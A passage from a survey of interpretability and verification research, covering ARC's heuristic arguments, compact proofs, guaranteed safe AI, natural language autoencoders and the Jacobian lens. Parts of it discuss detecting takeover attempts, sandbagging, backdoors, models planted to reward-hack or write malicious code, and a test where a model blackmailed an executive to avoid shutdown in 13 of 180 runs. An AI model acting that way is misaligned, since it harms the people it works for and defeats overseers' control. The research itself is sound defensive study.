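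None of these successes tests an explanation, however, because random weights contain no learned structure and the estimator doesn't need *π*. ARC has also studied two-layer networks with a very wide hidden layer, training only the second layer. Cumulant propagation should fail here in general, because training can make high-order cumulants important. ARC's answer is to include a table of the relevant coefficients in the explanation, which it believes an algorithm could learn alongside the network. The estimator must then sum an infinite series built from these coefficients. *Competing with sampling* reports only a partial solution to this step.

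In 2026, Wu and colleagues still listed trained networks as a key open problem. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares its programme to a proof by induction, in which random networks are part of the base case and the changes made by training are the inductive step. It expects the inductive step to be much harder. The base case is also unfinished, since nobody knows whether these methods can match sampling in very deep or narrow networks. ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd have opened a public contest to improve the estimators. In *Separate-Universe Response Closure for Deep ReLU Networks*, Cipo describes the task as using a network of 32 layers, each 256 neurons wide, with a limit of 2.72 × 10¹¹ operations. That is enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network.

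### Christiano's two bets

Paul Christiano, who worked on the 2022 paper on heuristic arguments, returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he says the success of ARC's plan depends mainly on two bets.

Christiano's first bet is that all computational phenomena have good explanations. Simulated billiard balls may surprisingly collect on one side of the table, or a search algorithm expected to work 1 per cent of the time may work 99 per cent of the time. Christiano thinks that in essentially every such case, people have eventually understood the result well enough that their analysis roughly matches the experiment. Machine learning looks like an exception, because anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated maths problems, but nobody can predict that rate by analysing how the model works. Christiano believes that neural networks differ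 from other computations only in being far more complex. He thinks this bet is very likely to be right.

Christiano's second bet is that explaining a phenomenon takes little more effort than discovering it did. Mathematicians have discovered thousands of curious patterns without machine learning, and have reliably explained them without it too. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, now finds much more complex behaviours, so perhaps it could find their explanations too. Christiano puts the chance of this at less than 50-50. The mathematical record may also be biased, because people tend to notice and work on phenomena they have some hope of understanding.

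He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. Those goals include finding explanations automatically and efficiently for models trained on real data, and using them to answer questions that sampling can't. He still thinks the plan is worth trying, partly because success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover, and partly because, if the plan will fail, ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

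### What a person would get from the explanation

A reader asked Christiano what an explanation of a chess program would look like. He replied that it should let people predict how often the program would beat a given opponent from a given position, using less computation than playing the games would take. It should also help them find positions that violate the assumptions the program's play depends on. But he said it would definitely not let anyone explain the rules of chess to a human, since no humans were involved in defining the process.

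The same goes for a model's motives. If the program sometimes chose not to play well, Christiano says, ARC's system would never report that the program wasn't trying, but it would estimate a lower probability of winning in those games. To detect a takeover attempt, people could ask the system how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated. The estimate should rise sharply when the attempt began. Christiano acknowledges that this would miss a takeover hidden so well that an investigation would find nothing.

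Under this plan, people would understand the model only in the weakest sense described in section 1, in which they act on the result of a computation. They might get a good answer about whether a model would sabotage its user's code and still have no idea how it would do so.

They would also have to turn the question into a precisely defined quantity. One commenter objected that nothing inside a model determines what its user wanted or what should count as a failure. Christiano answered that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is currently explaining only computations whose meaning is exact. He has some ideas about how to refer to properties that are harder to define, but says they are far from a complete account. ARC also says that the most neglected part of its agenda is the question of what a model should be aligned to.

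### Objections and ARC's replies

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) admits that it has no formal definition of "mechanistic", even though the matching sampling principle would be trivial without that word. Its rule of thumb is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour, either for the whole model or for any object derived from it. ARC illustrates the rule with a function that equals +1 for numbers with an even number of prime factors and −1 for the rest. Suppose someone wants its average over the numbers up to 2³⁰, checks 1,000 of them at random, and gets values that add up to 40. A sampling estimate would be 40/1,000, or 0.04. The mechanistic estimate is 40/2³⁰, which is practically zero, because it treats each unchecked value as equally likely to be +1 or −1.

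This estimate assumes that the values are uncorrelated, which nobody has proved. ARC replies that if they were correlated, there would be a heuristic argument that could correct the estimate. That makes the general principle hard to refute, because its defenders can always say that the missing argument exists but hasn't been found. The summary of a talk, *Low probability estimation*, suggests that the principle could be used to formally define mechanistic interpretability, but this looks circular as long as the principle contains the undefined word. ARC's individual problems are easier to test, because we can check whether an estimator does at least as well as sampling on them.

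Explanations might also be too hard to find. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, describes obstacles to the plan in a series of posts that ARC shared on its blog. One obstacle is that some of what a model does has no explanation inside the model. For example, a language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in American politics, but the model contains only the resulting association. An explanation has to take some facts like this as given. But an explanation that could also take as given that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to would be useless for detecting deception.

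The Alignment Research Center (ARC) replies that the world and the model should be treated differently, because training has heavily optimised a model's parameters to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, whereas nothing has optimised nature to do so. An estimator may therefore learn from samples what sort of inputs the model receives, as long as it reasons mechanistically about what the model does with them. This distinction is sensible, but ARC says it has spent very little time thinking concretely about how to put it into practice.

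Another obstacle is deciding which facts to explain. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two. A program searching for the best explanation of the model's behaviour could waste its whole budget deriving the theory of gravity and never get to the parts of the model that matter for safety. ARC now avoids this choice by aiming to capture all the structure the model has learned, which is a clearer but much more ambitious goal. Christiano expects an enormous amount of unstructured detail to remain, which the estimator would examine more finely given more computing time.

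The Alignment Research Center (ARC) can't yet meet this standard even for the simplest networks. Christiano says that explaining the AlgZoo models, a collection of tiny networks trained on algorithmic tasks, would be a huge milestone. ARC says it doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of identifying structure, and that continued failure would be a huge red flag.

A third objection comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code beyond how it responds to inputs. If a model's weights were scrambled like this, a good explanation might exist, but nobody could recover it from the finished network. ARC's answer is to watch the training and record each new piece of structure as it appears, before anything can hide it. This is one reason ARC cares about the "train and explain"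 version. But this approach would not help with a model whose training nobody had monitored, such as a downloaded model or one trained years earlier.

Finally, the estimator may have to rely on an explanation that it can't check. Suppose a training algorithm tries huge numbers of random networks and keeps one whose average output happens to be unusually high. An explaining algorithm with access to the training process could state in *π* that the network's average output is unusually high, but it might have no short way to demonstrate this, so the estimator would have to use the claim unverified. The Alignment Research Center considers this acceptable because the "train and explain" version already guarantees accuracy on average over the randomness of training. Requiring explanations that the estimator can verify would mean multiplying its allowed time by a factor as large as the number of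 parameters. For a model with a trillion parameters, an estimate that took one second would then take more than 30,000 years.

The guarantee applies only if someone ran the right explaining algorithm and reported its output honestly. An outside auditor with only the model and its explanation could check the explanation's estimates against samples for common behaviours, but not for the very rare ones that matter most. A formal proof avoids this problem because a program can check it no matter who wrote it. But proofs are usually much harder to find, since they have to rule out every correlation that is presumed absent in a heuristic argument.

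## Explanations in the form of proofs that a program checks

A program can check a formal proof because each step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. But someone first has to state exactly what is to be proved, and then find a proof.

### Compact proofs

Running a network on every possible input proves how accurate it is, but there are usually far too many inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether knowing a network's mechanism makes a shorter proof possible. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Transformers are the kind of network behind large language models, but these had only one layer, with a single attention head and no MLP. On average, the transformers gave the right answer for 99.92 per cent of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

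Each proof shows that a model's accuracy is at least a number *b*. A program calculates *b* from the model's weights, and a mathematical argument shows that the program never overstates the accuracy of any model with the same architecture. A person can follow the argument, but the calculation takes millions of steps. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in this calculation.

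The brute-force proof runs the model on every input. It gives the exact accuracy but needs about 140 trillion operations. To find a proof that needs fewer, the researchers first worked out how the models find the largest number. The attention head gives each number a weight, which grows about 3.4 times each time the number goes up by 1, so 40 gets nearly 500 times the weight of 35. The head then copies the numbers in proportion to their weights, so the model usually outputs the largest one.

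Because the head takes a weighted average, a proof can skip most inputs and check only simpler sequences, which keep the largest number and the last one and use at most one other. For example, if the model is right on sequences such as 12, 40, 12, 23 and 7, 40, 7, 23, it must also be right on 12, 40, 7, 23. Checking the simpler sequences takes about 34 million operations, and the proof guarantees 95.3 per cent accuracy on average. The proof assumes the worst possible order of the numbers, which lowers the accuracy it can guarantee.

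An even shorter proof avoids examining every combination of three numbers. It relies on the head giving little attention to numbers well below the largest, and assumes that these numbers have the worst possible effect. It takes about 2 million operations but guarantees an accuracy of only 70.2 per cent.

How a proof combines its worst cases matters a great deal. Suppose the model's margin of success is *f*(*x*, *y*) + *g*(*y*, *z*). A cheap lower bound takes the minimum of each term separately:

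min *f*(*x*, *y*) + min *g*(*y*, *z*) ≤ min [*f*(*x*, *y*) + *g*(*y*, *z*)]

The bound on the left is valid but may be far too low, because it allows *y* to be 5 in the first term and 60 in the second, which is impossible for a real input. If *g* depends mostly on *y*, moving the average of *g* over *z* into the first term helps, because most of the effect of *y* is then in that term. Without this trick, the shortest proof in the table below would guarantee only half as much.

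| Proof | Operations (approx.) | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Combinations of two numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without the trick | 2 million | 34.9% |

The savings in computation grow with the size of the problem. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The proof based on combinations of three numbers took under two minutes and guaranteed 88.4 per cent accuracy on average.

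A guarantee of 95.3 per cent accuracy for the four-number models still allows errors on about 790,000 inputs, so it couldn't rule out a backdoor.

### Small errors that add up

A proof has to allow for everything it leaves unexplained, which Gross and colleagues found to be the main obstacle. The attention weights in their models come from multiplying several matrices. In the product, one pattern, which tracks the size of each number, is about 620 times as strong as the next. A proof can keep that pattern and set a limit on the effect of the rest.

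When the researchers simplified each matrix separately, they had to assume that the small errors combined in the worst possible way. This made their limit on the total error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed practically nothing. They suspect that there is often no short explanation that people could understand for why such errors don't build up. In a deep network, the errors could build up over many more layers.

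Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, met a similar problem when they extended the method to a network with an MLP layer. Like the small network in section 1, it does modular addition, here with numbers that wrap around at 59. Earlier researchers had established what the layer does by running it on every input, but not how it does it. Yip and colleagues found that its neurons approximate an integral:

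∫ ReLU[cos(*k*(*a* + *b*)/2 + *φ*)] cos(*kc* + 2*φ*) d*φ* = ⅔ cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The inputs are *a* and *b*, *c* is a possible answer, *k* is a frequency, and *φ* runs from −π to π. The right-hand side is largest when *c* is the correct answer. Each neuron contributes one narrow rectangle, and together the rectangles approximate the area under the curve.

This let Yip and colleagues bound the layer's error for all inputs at once, using only the weights. The bounds were between 48 and 70 per cent of the average size of the integral, depending on the frequency, while the actual errors were only 3 to 5 per cent. The bounds are loose because they assume that each rectangle misses the curve by as much as the curve's steepest slope allows. Some of these errors cancel, but the researchers had no efficient way to calculate by how much, so they couldn't efficiently prove that the layer did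 its job well, even though they knew what it was doing.

A bound can also be used to judge how good an explanation is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to assess explanations from any other method, because a better explanation should give a tighter bound with less computation. Gross and colleagues found some evidence for this in proofs of the same length, where the bounds were tighter for models that fitted the simplified description more closely. If machines write most explanations, people could use these bounds to compare two of them without reading either.

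More recent work has kept to small targets. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses automated solvers to check claims about small circuits, such as whether a circuit makes the same decisions as a reference program on every input in a stated range. It explicitly does not aim to verify whole language models. After attempts to verify circuits found in trained networks failed, the researchers built circuits they could verify.

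### Provably safe systems

If trained networks are too messy to prove things about, developers could replace them with something simpler. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose using neural networks to discover knowledge and algorithms, then running ordinary code that does the same job. They argue that the great advantage of neural networks is their ability to learn, and that other kinds of program could run just as efficiently once training is over.

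In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark gives the toy example of a network that learned to add numbers from training examples. An automated tool analyzed the network and wrote the algorithm it had learned as Python code. The researchers then used Dafny, a language for verifying programs, to prove that the code correctly adds any numbers, including ones outside the training set.

Tegmark and Omohundro want to do this with far more capable systems. An AI could write out its own knowledge as code, or a second AI could extract it using mechanistic interpretability. AI would then write a proof that the code meets a specification, which is a formal statement of what the code may and may not do. Secure hardware would run only code that has a valid proof. AI may write the code and the proof, but not the program that checks the proof. People would stay in charge of the specification, and AI would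 help them make it complete.

People would therefore have to understand the specification and have good reason to trust the checker and the hardware, but they wouldn't have to read the code or its proof. The extracted code doesn't have to match the original network perfectly, because the proof is about the code that runs. A poor extraction would make the system less capable but wouldn't invalidate the proof.

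Extending this approach from a network that adds numbers to one that holds a conversation is still mostly a hope. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves say the inner workings of language models look far too messy for easy formal verification. They expect AI to overcome this, but converting everything a model knows into code would require much of the complete account that researchers don't yet have.

They also argue that no other approach guarantees control of advanced AI. They cite Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof. They reason that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful enough AI may find it. But the theorem doesn't limit how long a proof can be, and the shortest one for a real system might be little shorter than a check of every case.

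### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a broader family of proposals, which includes Tegmark and Omohundro's. Each has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which shows that the AI, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model

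One proposed example is a system that screens requests for synthetic DNA. The world model describes how molecular structures cause disease, the specification rules out sequences that someone could use to make a pathogen, and the verifier checks that the risk from each requested sequence is below a set limit.

The verifier can check an AI's outputs one by one, so the AI can remain a black box. Dalrymple and colleagues think this may be easier than making the AI interpretable. For example, the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. But Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that which approach is easier will depend on the domain.

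People would still need to know what the specification permits. Ideally they could also inspect the world model, since a proof based on a false picture of the world guarantees little about the real one. They wouldn't need to read the proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, with a proof short enough for people to read and check. They consider level 9 sufficient for a formal proof, because people then need to understand only the checking program to trust the proof, and that program can be a few hundred lines long.

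Even a sound proof is only as reliable as the world model it assumes. If the probability that the model is wrong at each step is at most *ε*, a system that provably behaves well for *n* steps in the model will do so in reality with a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. When *ε* is one in a million and *n* is a million, this lower bound is only about 37 per cent.

### Deciding what to prove

Gross and colleagues could specify exactly what a correct answer was, because every list of numbers has a largest one. It is much harder to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, because whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about borderline cases.

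Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring instead that the AI never give advice it believes to be harmful. Verifying this would require a reliable way to read the AI's beliefs, which brings back the problem of understanding its internals. Another option is to use a proxy for harm that is easier to measure, but an AI that optimises hard against the proxy may find harmful actions that satisfy it.

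A specification can also contain neural networks that have learned concepts such as "harm" from examples. This would make the specification much easier to write, but the proof would then be about a concept that nobody can fully spell out. The proof could be valid even if what the network classifies as harm differed from what people consider harmful.

It is sometimes easier to specify the behaviour of a whole system than that of one part. Nobody can write down exactly what it means for a self-driving car's camera software to recognise every pedestrian, but a rule that the car must not hit anyone is much easier to state. Tegmark and Omohundro also point to useful properties that are already easy to formalise, for example that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. Proofs of such properties could prevent some disasters, such as the theft of a powerful model, but people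 would learn little from them about what that model would do for its authorised users.

### The physical world

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that formal verification works by deduction from complete sets of rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no comparable sets of rules. Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proposals in this area would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since researchers don't yet know what all of human DNA does.

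*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who adds that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant the next time physicists revise their theories. This worry seems less serious. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that today's theories are extremely reliable in certain domains, and that a specification can require the system to stay within them. But they acknowledge that physics alone can't determine whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

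Martinez Suñe replied to Dickson that the framework doesn't require guaranteeing a zero failure rate, since a specification can set a maximum probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues give three further replies. A world model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee weakens where knowledge is poor. Every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. And if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, it must be possible to model the world accurately enough to check those plans.

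The last reply is the least convincing. An AI needs to find only one plan that works, whereas a verifier has to rule out harm in every situation the world model allows. The AI's knowledge of the world might also be as hard for people to inspect as the rest of its network.

Human behaviour is especially difficult to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model could list a range of things each person might do, and the verifier could check them all. This avoids having to predict anyone exactly, but the wider the range, the fewer actions the verifier could approve. A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the framework, asked how anyone would construct such a range for human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit people's psychology. Another commenter thought most of the plan was unlikely to help if powerful AI arrived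 soon, but saw a use for AI in making software more secure. Hatfield-Dodds also likes the idea of verified software, but doesn't think it can replace other work on AI safety.

### Proof compared with heuristic argument

Even with a perfect specification, a proof has to allow for the worst case of every unexplained error. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that this makes proofs unworkable for large networks.

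If a calculation contains 100 independent errors, each of which could add or subtract 1, their total will typically be around 10. A proof that can't establish that the errors are independent has to allow for a total of 100. ARC applied a heuristic argument to the same kind of model that Gross and colleagues studied, approximating the error terms instead of assuming the worst. Its estimates were much closer to the models' true accuracy than the proven bounds were. Gross and colleagues also suggest heuristic guarantees as a possible way to avoid the build-up of errors.

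But a heuristic estimate can be badly wrong, as it was for primes that differ by one. ARC gives the example of a neuron that detects curves and passes its signal to another. A proof of how the second neuron will respond must show that no other neuron cancels the signal, while a heuristic argument can assume this until someone finds one that does. If an attacker had hidden such a neuron in the network, the heuristic estimate would be wrong until someone discovered it, whereas an attempted proof would fail at the step of ruling it out.

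## The view that people can rely on layered summaries while machines hold the detail

A heuristic estimate or a formal proof gives people a number or a guarantee, but they may learn very little from it about how the model works. Some researchers would rather have machines hold the complete account and write short descriptions of it for people to read. A reader who wanted to know more about one part could open its description to find more detailed ones underneath. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a research agenda by Barez, proposes this kind of explanation for experts such as doctors, who could begin with a general description and ask for mechanistic detail when they needed it.

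Layered summaries are appealing because they reduce how much a person has to read. Suppose a machine sorts a model's million features into groups of ten, sorts those groups into larger groups of ten, and so on until one description covers the whole model. A reader who starts at the top and picks one of ten entries at each level can reach any feature in six steps, after reading only 60 short descriptions.

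Layered summaries work well for someone who knows where to look. But a person who wants to know whether anything in the model would lead it to sabotage its user's code must either read every description or trust that the higher-level ones include any such problem. The proposal therefore depends on how accurate the descriptions are and whether readers can tell when one is wrong.

### Labels for features and groups of features

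The lowest level of such an account would consist of labels for single neurons or features. Barez credits Bills and colleagues (2023) with showing that GPT-4 could write explanations for the neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller model. In the usual procedure, a language model reads passages that strongly activate a feature and proposes a label, such as "dogs". A second model uses only the label to predict how strongly the feature will respond to each word of new text. The closer its predictions are to the real activations, the higher the label's score.

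*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes labelling as the slowest stage in using a sparse autoencoder, and the one where the process becomes less reliable. A label can score highly and still miss rare exceptions. If 990 of the 1,000 passages that activate a feature are about dogs and the other ten contain passwords, the label "dogs" is right 99 per cent of the time, but a security auditor would care more about the ten passages with passwords.

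The score also measures only when a feature is active, not what it does. A feature that responds to insults might make the model more polite or more hostile. To find out, researchers have to strengthen or suppress the feature and see whether the output changes as the label suggests. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) cites several earlier studies, some on single neurons, in which explanations in ordinary language proved unreliable guides to a model's behaviour.

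*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) presents a language model that labels a feature from its direction, without using any text that activates the feature. It can label features that were not in its training data. This could make labelling much less work, but a person who doubts a label still needs examples or an intervention to check it.

At the next level up, Ameisen and colleagues group related features in their attribution graphs into "supernodes". In the graph for the acronym DAG, for example, one box can stand for several features that respond to "Digital". A person can follow a few boxes much more easily than hundreds of nodes, but can't see the differences inside each box. Suppose one feature in a supernode raises the score of some output by 5 and another lowers it by 4. The reader sees a net influence of only 1, but on a prompt that activates only the first feature, the influence would be 5.

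Somebody also has to decide which features belong together. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) object in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* that simplified stand-ins for a model, including its features and circuits, contain the explainer's abstractions, which readers can easily mistake for the model's own. Deliberate simplification is common in science and often a virtue, but scientists usually know what they have left out, while a reader who sees only the summary does not.

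### Agents that investigate a question

Labels written in advance can't answer every question a person might ask. An interpretability agent is a language model with tools for running experiments on another model. When someone asks a question, the agent forms a hypothesis, tests it and reports back in ordinary language. One early example is MAIA, the Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent, from 2024.

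Barez wants such agents to correct models as well as explain them. In one of his examples, a diagnostic model attributes a patient's fatigue to iron deficiency, partly because the condition is common in the patient's age group. The doctor knows that this assumption fails for the patient's subgroup and tells the agent. The agent works out which features might encode the assumption, locates them, compares several ways of editing them, and applies the edit that does the least damage elsewhere. It then checks that the model can still diagnose iron deficiency in other patients.

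This system doesn't exist yet. Barez would judge its explanations by whether they help experts catch mistakes, so an explanation that persuaded a doctor to accept a wrong diagnosis would count as a failure. The doctor would never have to read a circuit, but would have to trust the agent's report on what it found and what else its edit changed.

### Models that put activations into words

A label describes a feature in general, but a person may want to know what a model is computing at one moment in one conversation. Researchers have trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in English. This training requires examples in which the researchers already know what the activations encode, and such examples are hard to obtain.

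Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this problem with two copies of the model under study. The first copy turns an activation *h* into a paragraph of English. The second sees only the paragraph and tries to rebuild the activation, producing *ĥ*. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, explains that researchers can't check directly whether the paragraph is accurate, so they count it as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. Training rewards the first copy for paragraphs that help the second. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained:

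1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

Here *h̄* is the average activation. A system that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

The two copies first learn from summaries of the text that produced each activation, which brings their score to about 0.3 or 0.4. Further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8, so even the best of these systems fails to recover about a fifth of the variance.

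Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested one description by editing it. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ends in "grab it", and the model usually ended the second line with "rabbit". The description of its activation at the end of the first line already repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese in the description, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's real activation. When the added difference was large enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the change worked only about half the time.

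The same description also contains material unrelated to the prompt, including a sentence about wearing a white jacket and painting in the summer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call such errors confabulations. They find that a false detail usually fits the general theme. For example, a description of a text about a historical dynasty might name a king whom the text never mentions. Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring words are more likely to be true, so the researchers look for repeated themes rather than rely on single statements.

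Even a partly wrong description can be a useful lead. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language wasn't English. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. They could read those examples directly, so their conclusion no longer depended on the descriptions.

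### Whether the words describe the model or only its input

An activation carries a lot of information about the text the model has just read. An activation reader could recover that text and answer questions about it from its own general knowledge, and the answers would look like insight into the model that produced the activation.

Li and colleagues tested this with the kind of questions earlier researchers had used to evaluate activation readers, such as which currency a country uses. They compared two kinds of reader with an ordinary language model that saw only the input text. On activations from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the better reader answered 64 per cent of the questions correctly on average, the same as the text-only model. On a Ministral model of similar size, the reader scored 61 per cent and the text-only model scored 68. So good results on these questions are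 not evidence that a reader has learned anything about the model's internals.

In a second experiment, they trained models on biographies of fictional people and asked the readers about those people. When the facts fitted what a person's name suggested, the better reader named the right country of origin 72 per cent of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, this fell to 3 per cent. With invented names and invented facts, neither reader answered any question correctly on any of six topics, although the model under study had learned the facts.

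They also tried the reverse, teaching the invented facts about these people to the reader but not to the model it was reading. The reader should then have scored zero, because the other model's activations contained none of those facts. It answered between 12 and 45 per cent of the questions correctly, depending on the topic, because it reported what it had been taught as if it came from the other model.

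These experiments used fairly small models and did not include natural language autoencoders, which have since done better on a related test. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied a reader trained on an original model, unchanged, to three *taboo* versions of that model, which had been trained further to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The reader gave a different answer for each version even though all three processed the same text, so it can't have been just reconstructing the text.

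Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, subtracted the original model's activations from a taboo model's and had an activation reader describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the taboo models they tried, so activation readers can sometimes tell people something that isn't in the input. But a secret word that shapes a model's replies throughout a game is probably much easier to find than a backdoor that responds to one rare phrase.

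A further doubt about training a reader by reconstruction is that a paragraph might identify an activation without describing it, as a library's catalogue number identifies a book. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a study by Chalnev, whose system wrote descriptions that picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as evidence that the reconstruction worked, not that the descriptions were good. Simple linear classifiers sorted the same activations into categories better than the system did.

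*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) makes the answers easier to check by splitting the job between two models. The first turns an activation into text without being given the question, and the second answers from that text alone, so people can read what the answer was based on. However, the first model is trained to reconstruct the input text, so this method may miss whatever the model under study has added to the input.

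### The global workspace claim

In neuroscience, global workspace theory holds that people become conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace that many specialised brain processes can read. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, claim that language models have something similar. They describe a small set of internal representations that a model can report, hold in mind on request and reason with, alongside a much larger volume of processing that it can't report. They take no position on whether models have subjective experience.

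If they are right, the line between summary and detail could follow a division that already exists inside the model, with people reading the workspace and machines handling the rest.

To find the workspace, Gurnee and colleagues measure how a small change in a layer's activations would affect the activations in the final layer, at the same word and at later ones. They average this over a thousand prompts:

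*J* = E[∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*(layer)]

The researchers' tool, called the Jacobian lens, multiplies an activation by *J* and passes the result through the model's own output step to score every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

For example, the researchers gave Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the lens at the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with a hidden intermediate step like this, swaps produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

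The lens captures only a small part of each concept's internal representation, but this kind of reasoning seems to depend mostly on that part. In a larger test, Gurnee and colleagues measured each hidden concept by a separate method and split the result into the part the lens captures, typically 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the captured part changed the answer as expected on 61 per cent of prompts, compared with 28 per cent for swapping the remainder. The latter figure fell to 6 per cent when the researchers also stopped the change from feeding back into the captured part.

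The workspace's contents account for less than a tenth of the variance in the model's activations. Most sparse autoencoder features also lie outside the workspace, and many of them relate to syntax and bookkeeping. The lens produces almost nothing readable from the first third of the layers, though Gurnee and colleagues aren't sure whether that is because of the model itself or because the lens fails there.

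A model can do whole tasks without using the workspace. Claude can continue a passage of text and break each line at about the right width, which requires tracking how many characters the line contains. No numbers appear in the lens while it does this. When the researchers swapped the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties, the line breaks stayed where they were. But when they asked Claude how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. Claude had used the line's length all along, but that information entered the workspace only when the researchers asked about it.

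The lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads, shows up as two separate words. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes a way to score whole phrases. To check whether the ranking depends on the activation, the researchers substitute a different activation while keeping the candidate phrases fixed. A list of words also doesn't show how the concepts relate to each other, and some of the lists make no sense to the researchers.

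Gurnee and colleagues therefore don't claim that watching the workspace is enough to catch a misaligned model. Misbehaviour that training had reinforced often enough might become automatic, like the line breaks, and never appear there. The workspace is a sensible place for a person to start reading, but it holds only what the model can report, and people may need to know about things the model can't report.

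### Audits of models with planted flaws

Researchers can test these tools on models with deliberately planted flaws. Gurnee and colleagues looked at one model trained to exploit the biases of the systems that grade its answers and another trained to write malicious code. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" for the first model and "secretly" and "trick" for the second, even on ordinary prompts where the models' behaviour looked normal.

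Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked AI agents to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with a natural language autoencoder found the root cause more effectively than agents with other tools. They could succeed without seeing the training data that had caused the problem, whereas agents in earlier work had needed to see it.

A test on a model with no planted flaw shows why an auditor might want to examine a model's internals. Gurnee and colleagues placed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It never tried to in 180 runs, but words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens. When the researchers suppressed the directions for these words, the share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. An auditor who saw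 only the original results might have concluded that the model would never attempt blackmail.

Audits like these show that a tool can find some flaws. Researchers can count how many planted flaws it misses, but not how many accidental ones, which may be rarer or more diffuse than any a researcher would plant, and harder to describe.

### Explanation as a conversation

All of these tools give a person something to read. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that the model also teach its user. In what they call agentic interpretability, a model talks with a person, tracks what the person knows and finds confusing, and adjusts its explanations accordingly. It might offer a clarification that nobody asked for, or quiz the person to find gaps in their understanding. At the end, it could write a report for other people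 to criticise.

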